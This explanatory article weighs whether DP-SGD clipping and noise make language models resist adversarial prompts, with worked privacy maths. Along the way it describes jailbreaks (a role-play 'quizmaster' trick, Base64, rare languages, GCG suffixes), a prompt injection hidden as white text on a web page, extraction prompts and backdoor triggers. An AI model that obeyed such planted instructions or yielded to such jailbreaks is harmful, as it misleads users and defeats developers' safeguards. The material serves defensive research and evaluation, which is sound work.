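# Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection as Training for Adversarially Robust Language Models

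## The attacks, the two techniques and the terms

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, gradient clipping limits how much any single example can change the parameters, and noise injection adds random numbers either to those changes or to values inside the model. Privacy researchers combined the two techniques in DP-SGD, an algorithm that clips each example's gradient and adds calibrated noise to the result, so that the finished model depends very little on any one training record.

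The same procedure might also help a model resist adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model do what its developer or operator does not want. A model trained with noise may be harder to disrupt, but this depends largely on what the noise disturbed and what the attacker changes.

### Two gradients

Training uses a loss, L(θ; x, y), to measure the error of a model with parameters θ on input x when the desired output is y. A gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each adjustable number is increased on its own.

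The parameter gradient, ∇θL, is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter when the text is fixed. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of training methods, computes this gradient on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

The input gradient, ∇xL, measures how the loss changes with the input while the parameters stay fixed. Training does not use it directly, but an attacker with a copy of the model can. Text is made of separate tokens and cannot be changed continuously, so the attacker computes gradients for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), uses them to shortlist promising token swaps, and tests those swaps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack, works this way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), GCG adjusted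 twenty tokens at the end of a request over 250 steps, with a batch of 512 candidates.

Per-example clipping replaces an example's parameter gradient g with g × min(1, C/‖g‖), whose length is at most the chosen bound C. This formula does not involve the input gradient. For example, a simple classifier might score a text as w·x, where x lists how often each word occurs and w holds a weight for each word. Its parameter gradient is a multiple of x, and its input gradient is the same multiple of w. Clipping limits how much one text can change the weights in one step, but the weights can still grow over many steps, and when they are large, a small change of wording can change the score a lot. Without noise, clipping also limits the weights indirectly, because T steps of size at most ηC, where η is the learning rate, can move them by at most ηTC in total. After ten thousand steps, that limit is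 ten thousand times looser than the limit on one step, and it constrains the input gradient even less in a network with many layers, where slopes multiply from layer to layer.

Many attackers never compute a gradient. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose gradient-free attacks for *PromptRobust* so that they could also use them on proprietary models whose parameters they could not see.

### Fine-tuning, safety training and LoRA

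Developers pre-train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use "fine-tuning" for any parameter update that adapts a model to a later task. That includes most safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. For safety training, developers use supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates the model based on people's preferences between answers.

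Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, LoRA learns a correction BA, where B might be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096. The model then computes with W + BA. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. This helps private training because clipping and noise then apply to a much shorter gradient. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits such techniques and careful choice of training settings with keeping privately fine-tuned models competitive. Still, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, describe DP-SGD as reducing both final accuracy and the amount a model learns from each example.

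Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can compromise a model's refusals. A fair test of noisy fine-tuning therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same data without noise, to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the fine-tuning.

### Four kinds of adversarial prompt

An extraction prompt gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. Suppose a pottery studio fine-tunes a model on its emails, and one email reads "The spare key is under the blue jug by the kiln." A stranger types "The spare key is under" and the model completes the sentence. Such attacks work better the more the attacker already knows, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In one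 case, researchers recovered fragments of newspaper articles by giving the model one sentence and letting it continue from its own output.

A jailbreak gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request that it should refuse. For example, a puzzle assistant trained never to give away crossword answers might do so when a user asks it to play a quizmaster who reads the solutions aloud. Vassilev and colleagues sort hand-written jailbreaks into two families. Some create a conflict between a model's objectives, as the quizmaster request does between following instructions and refusing. Others put the request in a form that the safety training didn't cover but the model can still handle, such as a less common language or Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Attackers can also find jailbreaks by gradient search or use another language model to write them.

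In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about bread. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to recommend one brand of flour, and the assistant ends its summary with an advertisement for that brand. The attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim.

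Small wording changes can flip a classifier's answer. For example, a model can label "The soup was lovely" as praise and "The soup was lovley" as a complaint. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues made such changes to the instructions that tell a model which task to perform. They introduced typos, swapped in synonyms, or added irrelevant text such as "and true is true" repeated five times. Two methods of replacing words cut performance by 31% and 33% on average across their datasets (the paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks), and the repeated phrase cut it by 11%. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna-13B and 8% for GPT-4. Because of the cost, the researchers did not attack GPT-4 directly and tested it only on prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT, which probably makes it look more robust than it is.

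Publications use these terms differently. The software-security foundation OWASP, in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack and also recognises prompt injections that the user types in. Zhu and colleagues apply "adversarial prompt" even to innocent typos, and admit that this stretches the term. The narrower meanings above matter here because a defence can work against one kind of attack but not the others. For example, removing every trace of the pottery email from a model would not stop the quizmaster trick.

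### Attacks on training data

In all four examples, the attacker supplies only text at the time of use, without changing the model's parameters. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips examples into the training set and so changes the parameters. Li and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding prompt-only attacks from their survey of fine-tuning security.

A backdoor attack involves both training and prompting. The attacker poisons the training data to plant a behaviour, then switches it on with a trigger in the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe triggers that act as universal jailbreaks, unlocking any request to which the attacker adds them. Per-example clipping could plausibly interfere with the planting, since it limits how much each poisoned example contributes. It can't interfere with an ordinary jailbreak in this way, because the attacker adds nothing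 to the training data.

### Where the noise goes

Developers can add noise to parameter gradients, embeddings or activations during training, and to inputs or activations when someone uses the finished model. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes between prompt and answer.

| Place of the noise | Stage | What it disturbs | Attacks that proponents claim it counters |
|---|---|---|---|
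| Parameter gradients | Training | The updates to the parameters, as in DP-SGD | Extraction prompts; membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data); poisoned data |
| Embeddings or activations | Training | The model's internal representation of each training text | Small wording changes; jailbreaks |
| Inputs or activations | Use | The prompt itself, or the internal values while the model answers | Small wording changes; jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters |

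The case for gradient noise rests on privacy. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* presents private fine-tuning as a response to training-data extraction and membership inference. Even against these attacks, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes the measured effect of private fine-tuning on language models as unclear. *DP-SelFT* (2026), a method for private fine-tuning, promises "robustness to DP noise", meaning that training still works despite the noise. A model could have this property without being resistant to hostile prompts, or the reverse.

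Adding noise to embeddings comes closer to what a prompt attacker does, because changing a word changes its embedding. But random noise is a weak imitation of an attack. In a space of d dimensions, a random shift of length R typically moves only about R/√d along any one chosen direction. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of its length, whereas an attacker puts the whole shift into the most harmful direction. Worst-case perturbation training, like an attacker, searches for the harmful direction, then trains the model on it. It is a different technique from random noise, so a good result for one is not evidence for the other.

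Adding noise when a model is used requires no change to training. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. SmoothLLM, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a defence against direct prompting attacks, applies the idea to language models by randomly altering several copies of a prompt and combining the responses. Each prompt then requires several queries, and answers may get worse. A GCG suffix is a string of odd tokens that may stop working when a few characters change, but the quizmaster request is in plain English and would still work.

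### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal under a stated way of judging. In jailbreak papers, an "attempt" tends to mean everything the attacker tried for one request. Nguyen and colleagues give the common formula in this form, which allows up to K responses for each of n requests, counts a request as a success if any of its responses passes the judge, and divides the number of successes by n. Changing the judge, the set of requests or the attacker's budget can change the result as much as a real defence would.

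Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 requests and several scoring methods. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The success rate fell to 2.7% under a language-model judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Much of the gap came from responses that didn't answer the request. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English, which is plainly not a jailbreak. The researchers had no human labels to settle every disagreement between judges.

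A judge can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if a judge counts a share t of successful attacks and a share f of failed ones as successes, the expected measured success rate is tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models. If training with noise leaves a model rambling, a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count the rambling as a successful attack, while one that looks for useful content will count it as a successful defence.

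Requests need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, so answering the other nine may be acceptable.

Budget has the largest effect because more tries raise the chance that at least one works. If each independent try works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for ninety tries at p = 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between an attack allowed 392 responses per request (89% success) and GCG allowed one (31%). They also measured 83% success on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, by sampling fifty responses to each unmodified request at a setting that makes the output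 highly random. Shared benchmarks do not fix this because, as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out, using the same requests and judge still leaves each attack with its own search budget. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks carried out over a conversation, where more turns and retries let the attacker recover from refusals.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker can offset a defence by making more tries. Suppose noisy training cuts the chance of success per try from 1% to 0.1%. Over ninety tries, the attacker's overall success rate falls from about 60% to about 9%, which a paper could report as a large improvement. Over nine hundred tries, it rises back to about 59%.

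Real attackers also change their methods. Vassilev and colleagues write that a mitigation's effectiveness depends on how it handles unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. They want researchers to try to break their own defences, since many that look powerful soon fail against a new type of attack. A low success rate on a fixed list of known jailbreaks may show only that the model resists the jailbreaks on that list. The harder question for clipping and noise is whether a model trained with them resists prompts that were not used in training.

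## How clipped and noised fine-tuning works, step by step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version of DP-SGD that developers still use for language models. One step runs as follows:

1. Pick a random batch. Each training example enters with the same small probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the parameter gradient of each example separately.
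3. Scale any gradient longer than the bound C down to length C, and leave shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a random number to each coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The noise multiplier σ sets the strength of the noise.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

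Suppose a model has two parameters, a batch holds four examples, and C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.0). If the noise draw is (0.5, −0.7), the noisy sum is (1.4, 0.3), and dividing by four gives an update of (0.35, 0.075). Ordinary training would have used the average of the unclipped gradients, (0.825, 0.8).

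Global-norm clipping would shrink that average from a length of about 1.15 to 1, giving about (0.72, 0.70). Example 1 still dominates the result. Without it (and with the divisor still four), the average would be (0.075, −0.2), which is too short to be clipped and has a negative second coordinate. Example 1 therefore moves the globally clipped result by about 1.1. Under per-example clipping, it moves the average from (0.075, 0.05) to (0.225, 0.25), a distance of 0.25, or C/B, which is the most any example can move it, however large its gradient.

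Developers use global-norm clipping to keep a bad batch from disrupting training. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping after averaging usually suffices for this purpose. Results about this kind of gradient clipping are not evidence about DP-SGD.

### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random choices. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

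Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be the set of models that share any given property. In the pottery studio example, it might contain every model that completes "The spare key is under" with the right hiding place. Suppose training without the email would produce such a model once in ten thousand runs. At ε = 1, training with the email can produce one at most about 2.7 times in ten thousand, plus δ. At ε = 8, the limit is about 30%, because e^8 is nearly 3,000. Work on language models usually sets ε between 0.5 and 8, according to *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025).

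The δ term allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. It should be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could meet the definition.

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as changing one record. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* that an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for swapping one record for another. An ε of 4 in one paper can therefore correspond to an ε of 8 in another. Both definitions compare two training sets and don't involve prompts.

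### From a target ε to a noise multiplier

A developer normally chooses a target ε and calculates the σ needed to meet it. Random sampling greatly reduces the σ required. At q = 0.01, a given record is left out of about 99 steps in every hundred, and an observer doesn't know which ones. *PLRV-O* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the privacy loss per step as proportional to the square of the sampling rate.

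Costs also build up over the steps. Adding up a separate ε for each step would overstate the total, so Abadi and colleagues devised an accountant, a method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They proved that, within a certain range of ε, the guarantee holds if

σ ≥ c × q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε,

where T is the number of steps and c is a constant. Four times as many steps require only twice the noise.

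Many later accountants use the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions with an adjustable setting called the order, α. Yang (2025), in *DP-Adam-AC*, gives the cost of one step as

r(α) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ (α choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(α−j) × exp(j(j − 1)/(2σ²)),

with the sum running from j = 0 to α. Over T steps, ε = T × r(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), and the accountant keeps the smallest value it finds across many orders.

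With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and α = 20, each step adds about 0.000065 to the privacy loss, so ten thousand steps add 0.65. At δ = 0.00001, the last term adds 0.61. The total is 1.26, which matches the result Abadi and colleagues obtained for these settings with their own accountant. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. After forty thousand steps, their accountant gave 2.55, about double, as expected if the loss grows with the square root of the number of steps.

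To calibrate the noise, software repeats this calculation until it finds the smallest σ that meets the privacy target, so the developer must set the number of steps in advance. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) adapts a model with four billion parameters to summarise chat conversations, using 14,732 examples, ε = 4 and δ = 0.00002. Three passes through the data in batches of 1,024 make only 43 updates, for which the formula above gives a noise multiplier of a little over 1. The software raises an error if the developer tries to train for longer. Stopping early would still meet the privacy target, but the noise would have been stronger than necessary.

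Practice often departs from the assumptions behind the ε formula. The formula requires independent sampling, but Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data and cut it into groups for efficiency, and the tutorial also shuffles, so the formula's ε does not strictly apply to models trained this way. Developers also run many trials to choose settings, and each trial uses the private data. Gaponov and colleagues leave their own search out of the privacy accounting, which they describe as common.

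### Why the number of trained parameters matters

The noise has an independent coordinate for each of the d trained parameters, so its length is about σC√d, or 1,000σC for a million parameters. The sum of B clipped gradients is at most BC long, and reaches that length only if every gradient was at least C long before clipping and they all point the same way. With a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise is about as long as this maximum for a batch of 1,024 and about thirty times as long for a batch of 32.

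Training can still make progress because the noise spreads over all d directions and has a typical size of only σC along any one of them. A consistent signal adds up from step to step, while the noise changes direction and partly cancels. The noise still limits progress, however. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) analyses updates that use one clipped gradient plus noise. In its proof, a step with learning rate η lowers the expected loss by an amount proportional to η, but raises it by up to (L/2)η²C²(1 + dσ²), where L limits how fast the slope can change. A smaller learning rate shrinks the increase faster than the decrease, but training then needs more steps, and at a fixed ε more steps require more noise.

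A larger batch reduces the damage, since the noise in the averaged gradient has length σC√d/B. The reduction is less than proportional to B, because a larger batch also raises q and so requires a larger σ. For a fixed number of passes through the data, q is proportional to B and T to 1/B, so the rule above makes σ grow as √B. The ratio σ/B then falls as 1/√B, and a batch sixteen times as large leaves a quarter of the noise. Gaponov and colleagues point out that if the number of steps is fixed instead, the calibrated noise in the average does not depend on B. The gain at a fixed number of passes therefore comes from taking fewer steps.

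For this reason, a noise multiplier is hard to interpret without the batch size. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) reports much smaller multipliers for a model trained with a batch size of 256, reduced from 4,096 to save computing. By the square-root rule, the smaller batch would have made the noise in each averaged gradient about four times as large. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) organises its experiments around the ratio of noise to batch size.

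Gaponov and colleagues measured the effect on a small language model with 30 million parameters, trained from scratch. The best batch held 32 to 64 sequences of text without privacy and 1,024 to 4,096 at ε = 8. Across their experiments, the best batch sizes were near the point where the length of the averaged noise matched C. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover these settings, so this is an observation, not a derived rule. Each language-model result comes from a single training run. Larger models use far larger batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a batch size of about 500,000 for VaultGemma, which Google trained privately from the start. No graphics processor can hold a batch that large at once, so software adds up clipped gradients over many small groups, then adds the noise and makes a single update. Google DeepMind's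 tutorial builds its batch of 1,024 from 64 groups of 16.

LoRA instead reduces d, the number of trained parameters. Full fine-tuning of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the previous section adds noise of length 4,096σC. A rank-8 correction to the same matrix has 65,536 parameters, so the noise has length 256σC, one sixteenth as much.

Length is only part of the explanation. The gradient for a matrix of parameters is also a matrix, and it is a sum of separate patterns whose strengths are called singular values. In a language model, a few patterns account for most of the gradient. Dadsetan and Rudzicz apply a result from random matrix theory showing that if each entry of an m × n matrix receives noise of standard deviation s, any pattern weaker than about s × (mn)^(1/4) becomes indistinguishable from a random direction. That threshold is 64s for the full matrix and about 13.5s for one 4,096 ×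 8 LoRA factor, although the theory is only approximate when one side is so short. Noise therefore hides weak patterns in the data first, and LoRA preserves more of them.

The same researchers shrink the inflated singular values after adding the noise, which speeds up training. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because any calculation on a private result stays private if it does not use the original data again, a property called post-processing.

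*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* makes a simpler adjustment, setting LoRA's scaling constant to 512 instead of 32 in its private runs so that the trained correction has a larger effect. The larger constant also amplifies any noise the correction picked up during training.

### The bias that clipping introduces

Gaussian noise averages out to zero over many draws, but the error from clipping does not. Suppose nine examples have a gradient of +1 for some parameter and a tenth has −9. The gradients cancel, so the average loss is at a minimum and ordinary training would stay there. With C = 1, the tenth example counts as −1, the average becomes +0.8, and training moves away from the minimum. A larger batch with the same mix of examples would have the same bias.

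Mukherjee and Liu show that clipped and noisy training can converge with probability one despite the bias. This requires that no example's gradient ever differs from the average by more than a fixed amount G, that C is larger than G, and that the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. For the ten examples, G is at least 9, so a bound of 1 is far too low. The condition is hard to meet for text, where a few examples can have very large gradients. The result also lets training continue forever with noise of constant strength, so the total ε grows without limit.

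*Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov et al., 2025) allows for such extreme gradients, even ones with infinite variance. Earlier proofs for this setting let C grow with the number of steps, which would force the noise to grow as well. The paper proves that with a fixed C, training comes close to the best solution with high probability but may never reach it. The remaining gap depends on both C and the noise. Raising C reduces the bias but increases each coordinate's noise proportionally.

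Gaponov and colleagues write the expected clipped gradient as λg + r, where g is the true gradient, λ is a positive number and r is an error in direction. If s is the typical distance between one example's gradient and the average, and C is the clipping threshold, r is at most 16λ times the smaller of s and s²/C. Most of the effect of clipping is therefore a change of scale, which a different learning rate can offset. The rest depends on how much the examples' gradients differ, so even heavy clipping does little harm when they are similar.

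To try to separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, once with clipping alone and once with clipping and noise. At C = 10, both versions reached a similar final loss, but the noisy one took longer. With C at 0.1 or 1, or with automatic clipping, the noisy version had a higher loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, though the gap narrowed later on. So in a robustness test, a noisy model and an ordinary one trained for the same number of steps may differ simply because the noisy one has learned less.

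### Choosing the clipping bound

Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training, and they used C = 4 in their tests on images of handwritten digits. Fine-tuning often uses much lower values. Yang, Wang and colleagues say that around 0.1 is often sufficient for large models, and Google DeepMind's tutorial uses 0.001.

Lowering the clipping bound C does not make training more private, because the noise shrinks along with the largest possible influence of an example. The accountant's formula therefore contains σ but not C. Once C is below the length of nearly every gradient, nearly every example contributes a vector of length C, and lowering C further only rescales the update. The signal and noise then shrink at the same rate, so the signal is not lost in noise, which Yang, Wang and colleagues warn can happen when the bound is too small.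 The bias from clipping remains, but a higher learning rate can make up for the smaller steps.

Gradient lengths change during training and differ between layers, so several methods adjust C as training proceeds. Yang's DP-Adam-AC records recent gradient lengths and can set C so that about 20% exceed it. Its privacy guarantee has two problems. First, the lengths come from private data, and the method uses them without adding noise. Second, to save memory, it clips the combined gradient of a small group of examples instead of each example's gradient. In a group of m examples, one example can then move the sum by more than C, roughly in proportion to m, while the noise stays at σC. The standard accounting therefore does not support the stated ε unless each group contains a single example.

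Khadangi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a separate controller during fine-tuning. The controller chooses a clipping bound for each pair of LoRA matrices and one noise multiplier for all of them. Its inputs include the loss and the quartiles of the gradient lengths, again without noise. If n pairs each get noise of σ times their own bound, one example can affect all n at once, so the combined protection equals that of a multiplier of only σ/√n. The accounting formula printed in the paper uses σ without correcting for n, so the stated ε may be too low.

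Some related methods avoid using unprotected statistics. DC-SGD estimates the distribution of gradient lengths with a differentially private histogram, and GeoClip learns from gradients that already contain noise.

### Adam, Muon and other kinds of noise

Most developers train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. DP-Adam does the same calculations with the clipped and noised gradient. This leaves ε unchanged because of the post-processing property of differential privacy, which says that further calculations on a private result don't weaken its guarantee if they don't use the training data again.

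But the noise interferes with the division. Suppose σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, so each coordinate of the averaged gradient has noise of about 0.001. One parameter has a true gradient of 0.0001 and another 0.00001. Without noise, Adam would move both about equally far. With noise, the average squared gradient is close to 0.000001 for both, so Adam divides both gradients by its square root, about 0.001, and the first parameter moves ten times as far as the second on average. Gaponov and colleagues note from earlier work that DP-Adam then behaves much like DP-SGD. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the noise's known variance from the average squared gradient.

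Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the averaged gradient of each parameter matrix with one whose patterns all have equal strength. It ignores the gradient's overall scale, so it is unaffected when clipping changes that scale. Gaponov and colleagues found that this advantage depended on batch size. In their language-model runs at ε = 8, DP-Muon had the lowest loss with batches up to 256, and DP-Adam had the lowest from 512 to 2,048. DP-Adam also had the lowest loss overall, 6.33 against 6.51 for DP-Muon. At their best batch sizes, four private optimisers had losses within 0.25 of each other, while in ordinary training the gap between Muon and plain gradient descent was 0.9.

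The noise need not be Gaussian. PLRV-O draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and randomizes the width of that distribution. This makes it possible to tune the shape of the noise to the task. PLRV-O reports its largest accuracy gains at ε below 1. Results for one kind of noise may not hold for another, even at the same ε.

### Records and users

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. Gaponov and colleagues count a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and point out that a document spread over several sequences is therefore not protected as a whole. If the pottery studio's owner wrote a hundred emails and each counts as a record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per email becomes, by the simplest calculation, ε = 100 for the owner, which offers no meaningful protection. The model could still learn a fact that appears in many emails, even if no single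 email has much influence.

User-level privacy treats all of a person's data as one record. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compares two ways to achieve it. Both begin by limiting how many examples each user may contribute. The first then samples individual examples as usual but adds enough noise to hide a user's full contribution. The second samples whole users and uses all the examples kept for each one. A higher limit keeps more data but requires more noise. For the first method, setting the limit at the median number of examples per user worked well. Ganesh and Charles also proved that this method needs far less noise than earlier analyses had required.

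Researchers fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on two public datasets, Stack Overflow questions and answers and news articles. Sampling users worked better in most cases, but sampling examples did better on the news data when the privacy requirement was strict or computing power was limited. Both methods improved on the model before fine-tuning.

SwiftKey is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), its developers report that some users contributed about 67,000 sentences and others only twenty. They sampled sentences uniformly, with an effective batch size of about 64,000, but allowed each user only once per batch, which limits a user's influence on any one update. A user with 67,000 sentences still appears in many more batches than one with twenty, so a guarantee that covers everyone has to use the heaviest user's sampling rate.

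## What theory guarantees, and against which attacks

The privacy proof for DP-SGD limits how much a change to the training data can alter the finished model. Researchers have used the same inequality to prove that a classifier withstands small changes to its input, but they had to add the noise somewhere other than the gradients.

### One prompt and two training sets

Take a prompt x that asks for something a model should refuse, and let S be the set of models that comply. If the training sets D and D′ differ by one record, the definition of differential privacy gives

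Pr[M(D) complies with x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) complies with x] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one training example can change a model's response to the same prompt. Suppose a developer trained an assistant many times without a particular email in the training data, and a jailbreak prompt worked on 90% of the resulting models. At ε = 0.1, with a negligible δ, the same prompt would work on between 89% and 91% of models trained with the email. The guarantee doesn't limit how much a model's response can change when an attacker rewords the prompt, which is how most jailbreaks work.

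The attacker can choose the prompt after studying the model. Running an attack on a finished model is post-processing, so S can be the set of models in which a GCG search finds a jailbreak. The guarantee therefore holds for every attack, including future ones. But it only limits how much one record can change the attack's success rate, which may be high with or without that record.

Suppose a developer downloads a pre-trained model, receives the studio's emails for fine-tuning, and hands the model back unchanged. The result is the same whatever the emails contain, so ε and δ are both zero for the fine-tuning data. No prompt can extract an email that the model never saw. Yet every jailbreak that worked on the downloaded model still works. A small ε can't imply resistance to jailbreaks, because even an ε of zero doesn't. (The zero also applies only to the emails, so an extraction prompt might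 still recover text from the pre-training data.)

A model can also be robust without being private. A program that answers every prompt with a sentence from its training data, such as "The spare key is under the blue jug by the kiln", ignores its input, so no prompt can make it give away crossword answers. But it reveals the key's location to every user.

Work on image classifiers draws the same distinction. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, call privately trained models "unshielded" against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. They also say that training for robustness doesn't protect the training data. They assume this rather than measure it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*,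 likewise write that private training doesn't necessarily produce the kind of robustness they prove, and that their own training method doesn't make the data private.

Lecuyer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that private training helps a model perform well on data outside its training set. That result concerns average performance on data from the same source as the training set. A classifier can perform very well on average and still fail on one text in a million, and an attacker only has to find one such text.

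### Several changed records

An attacker who poisons training data may control more than one record. To bound the effect of k records, remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Let P₀ be the probability of some event, such as a working backdoor, with all the records in place, and let Pₖ be its probability after the removal of k of them. Two steps give

P₀ ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ,

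and k steps give

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × Pₖ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This extension to several records is called group privacy. The table applies it to an event that would happen 1% of the time without the attacker's records, with δ = 0.00001. The last column also applies the inequality to the event not happening and gives the lower of the two limits.

| ε | Changed records, k | Factor e^(kε) | δ term | Highest possible probability |
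|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.00001 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.00016 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 10 | about 22,000 | 0.13 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 1 | about 2,980 | 0.00001 | 99.97% |

The bound in the last two rows is almost useless. With ten poisoned records at ε = 1, it can only help for events whose probability without poisoning is below about one in 25,000, and even then it allows the attacker a 13% chance of success. With thirteen or more records, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Keeping the factor to 2.7 for a hundred poisoned records would require ε = 0.01, far below the usual range of 0.5 to 8 for language models.

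An attack can fail even when the bound gives no guarantee, because the bound is derived only from the definition of differential privacy and takes the worst case for everything else. A privacy accountant designed for a particular algorithm can sometimes prove a tighter bound. Experiments are needed to measure how well clipping and noise protect against real poisoning.

Group privacy also limits safety training, because each refusal demonstration is a training record. Suppose a model resists a jailbreak 10% of the time, and the developer privately fine-tunes it on ten demonstrations at ε = 0.05. Apart from a tiny δ term, the ten records can raise any probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the new model can resist at most about 16.5% of the time. With thousands of demonstrations or an ε of 8, the limit disappears. Developers can also avoid it by leaving the noise out of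 safety training when the demonstrations aren't private.

### Moving the noise to the input

In PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues kept the inequality but treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. A layer near the start of the network adds random noise, which makes the network's score for each label random too. If the noise is strong enough, the scores are differentially private with respect to the pixels, so a small change to the image can change the average scores only by a limited amount.

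Let p be the average score of the leading label and q the highest average score of any other. An attack within the size limit can lower p to no less than (p − δ)/e^ε and raise q to no more than e^ε × q + δ. The leading label therefore stays ahead if

p > e^(2ε) × q + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0, and a picture of a stop sign scores 0.8 for "stop" and 0.2 for "yield". An attacker can push these scores to 0.49 and 0.33 at worst, so the classifier still chooses "stop". With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the limits are 0.42 and 0.49, and the proof no longer applies, although the attack might still fail.

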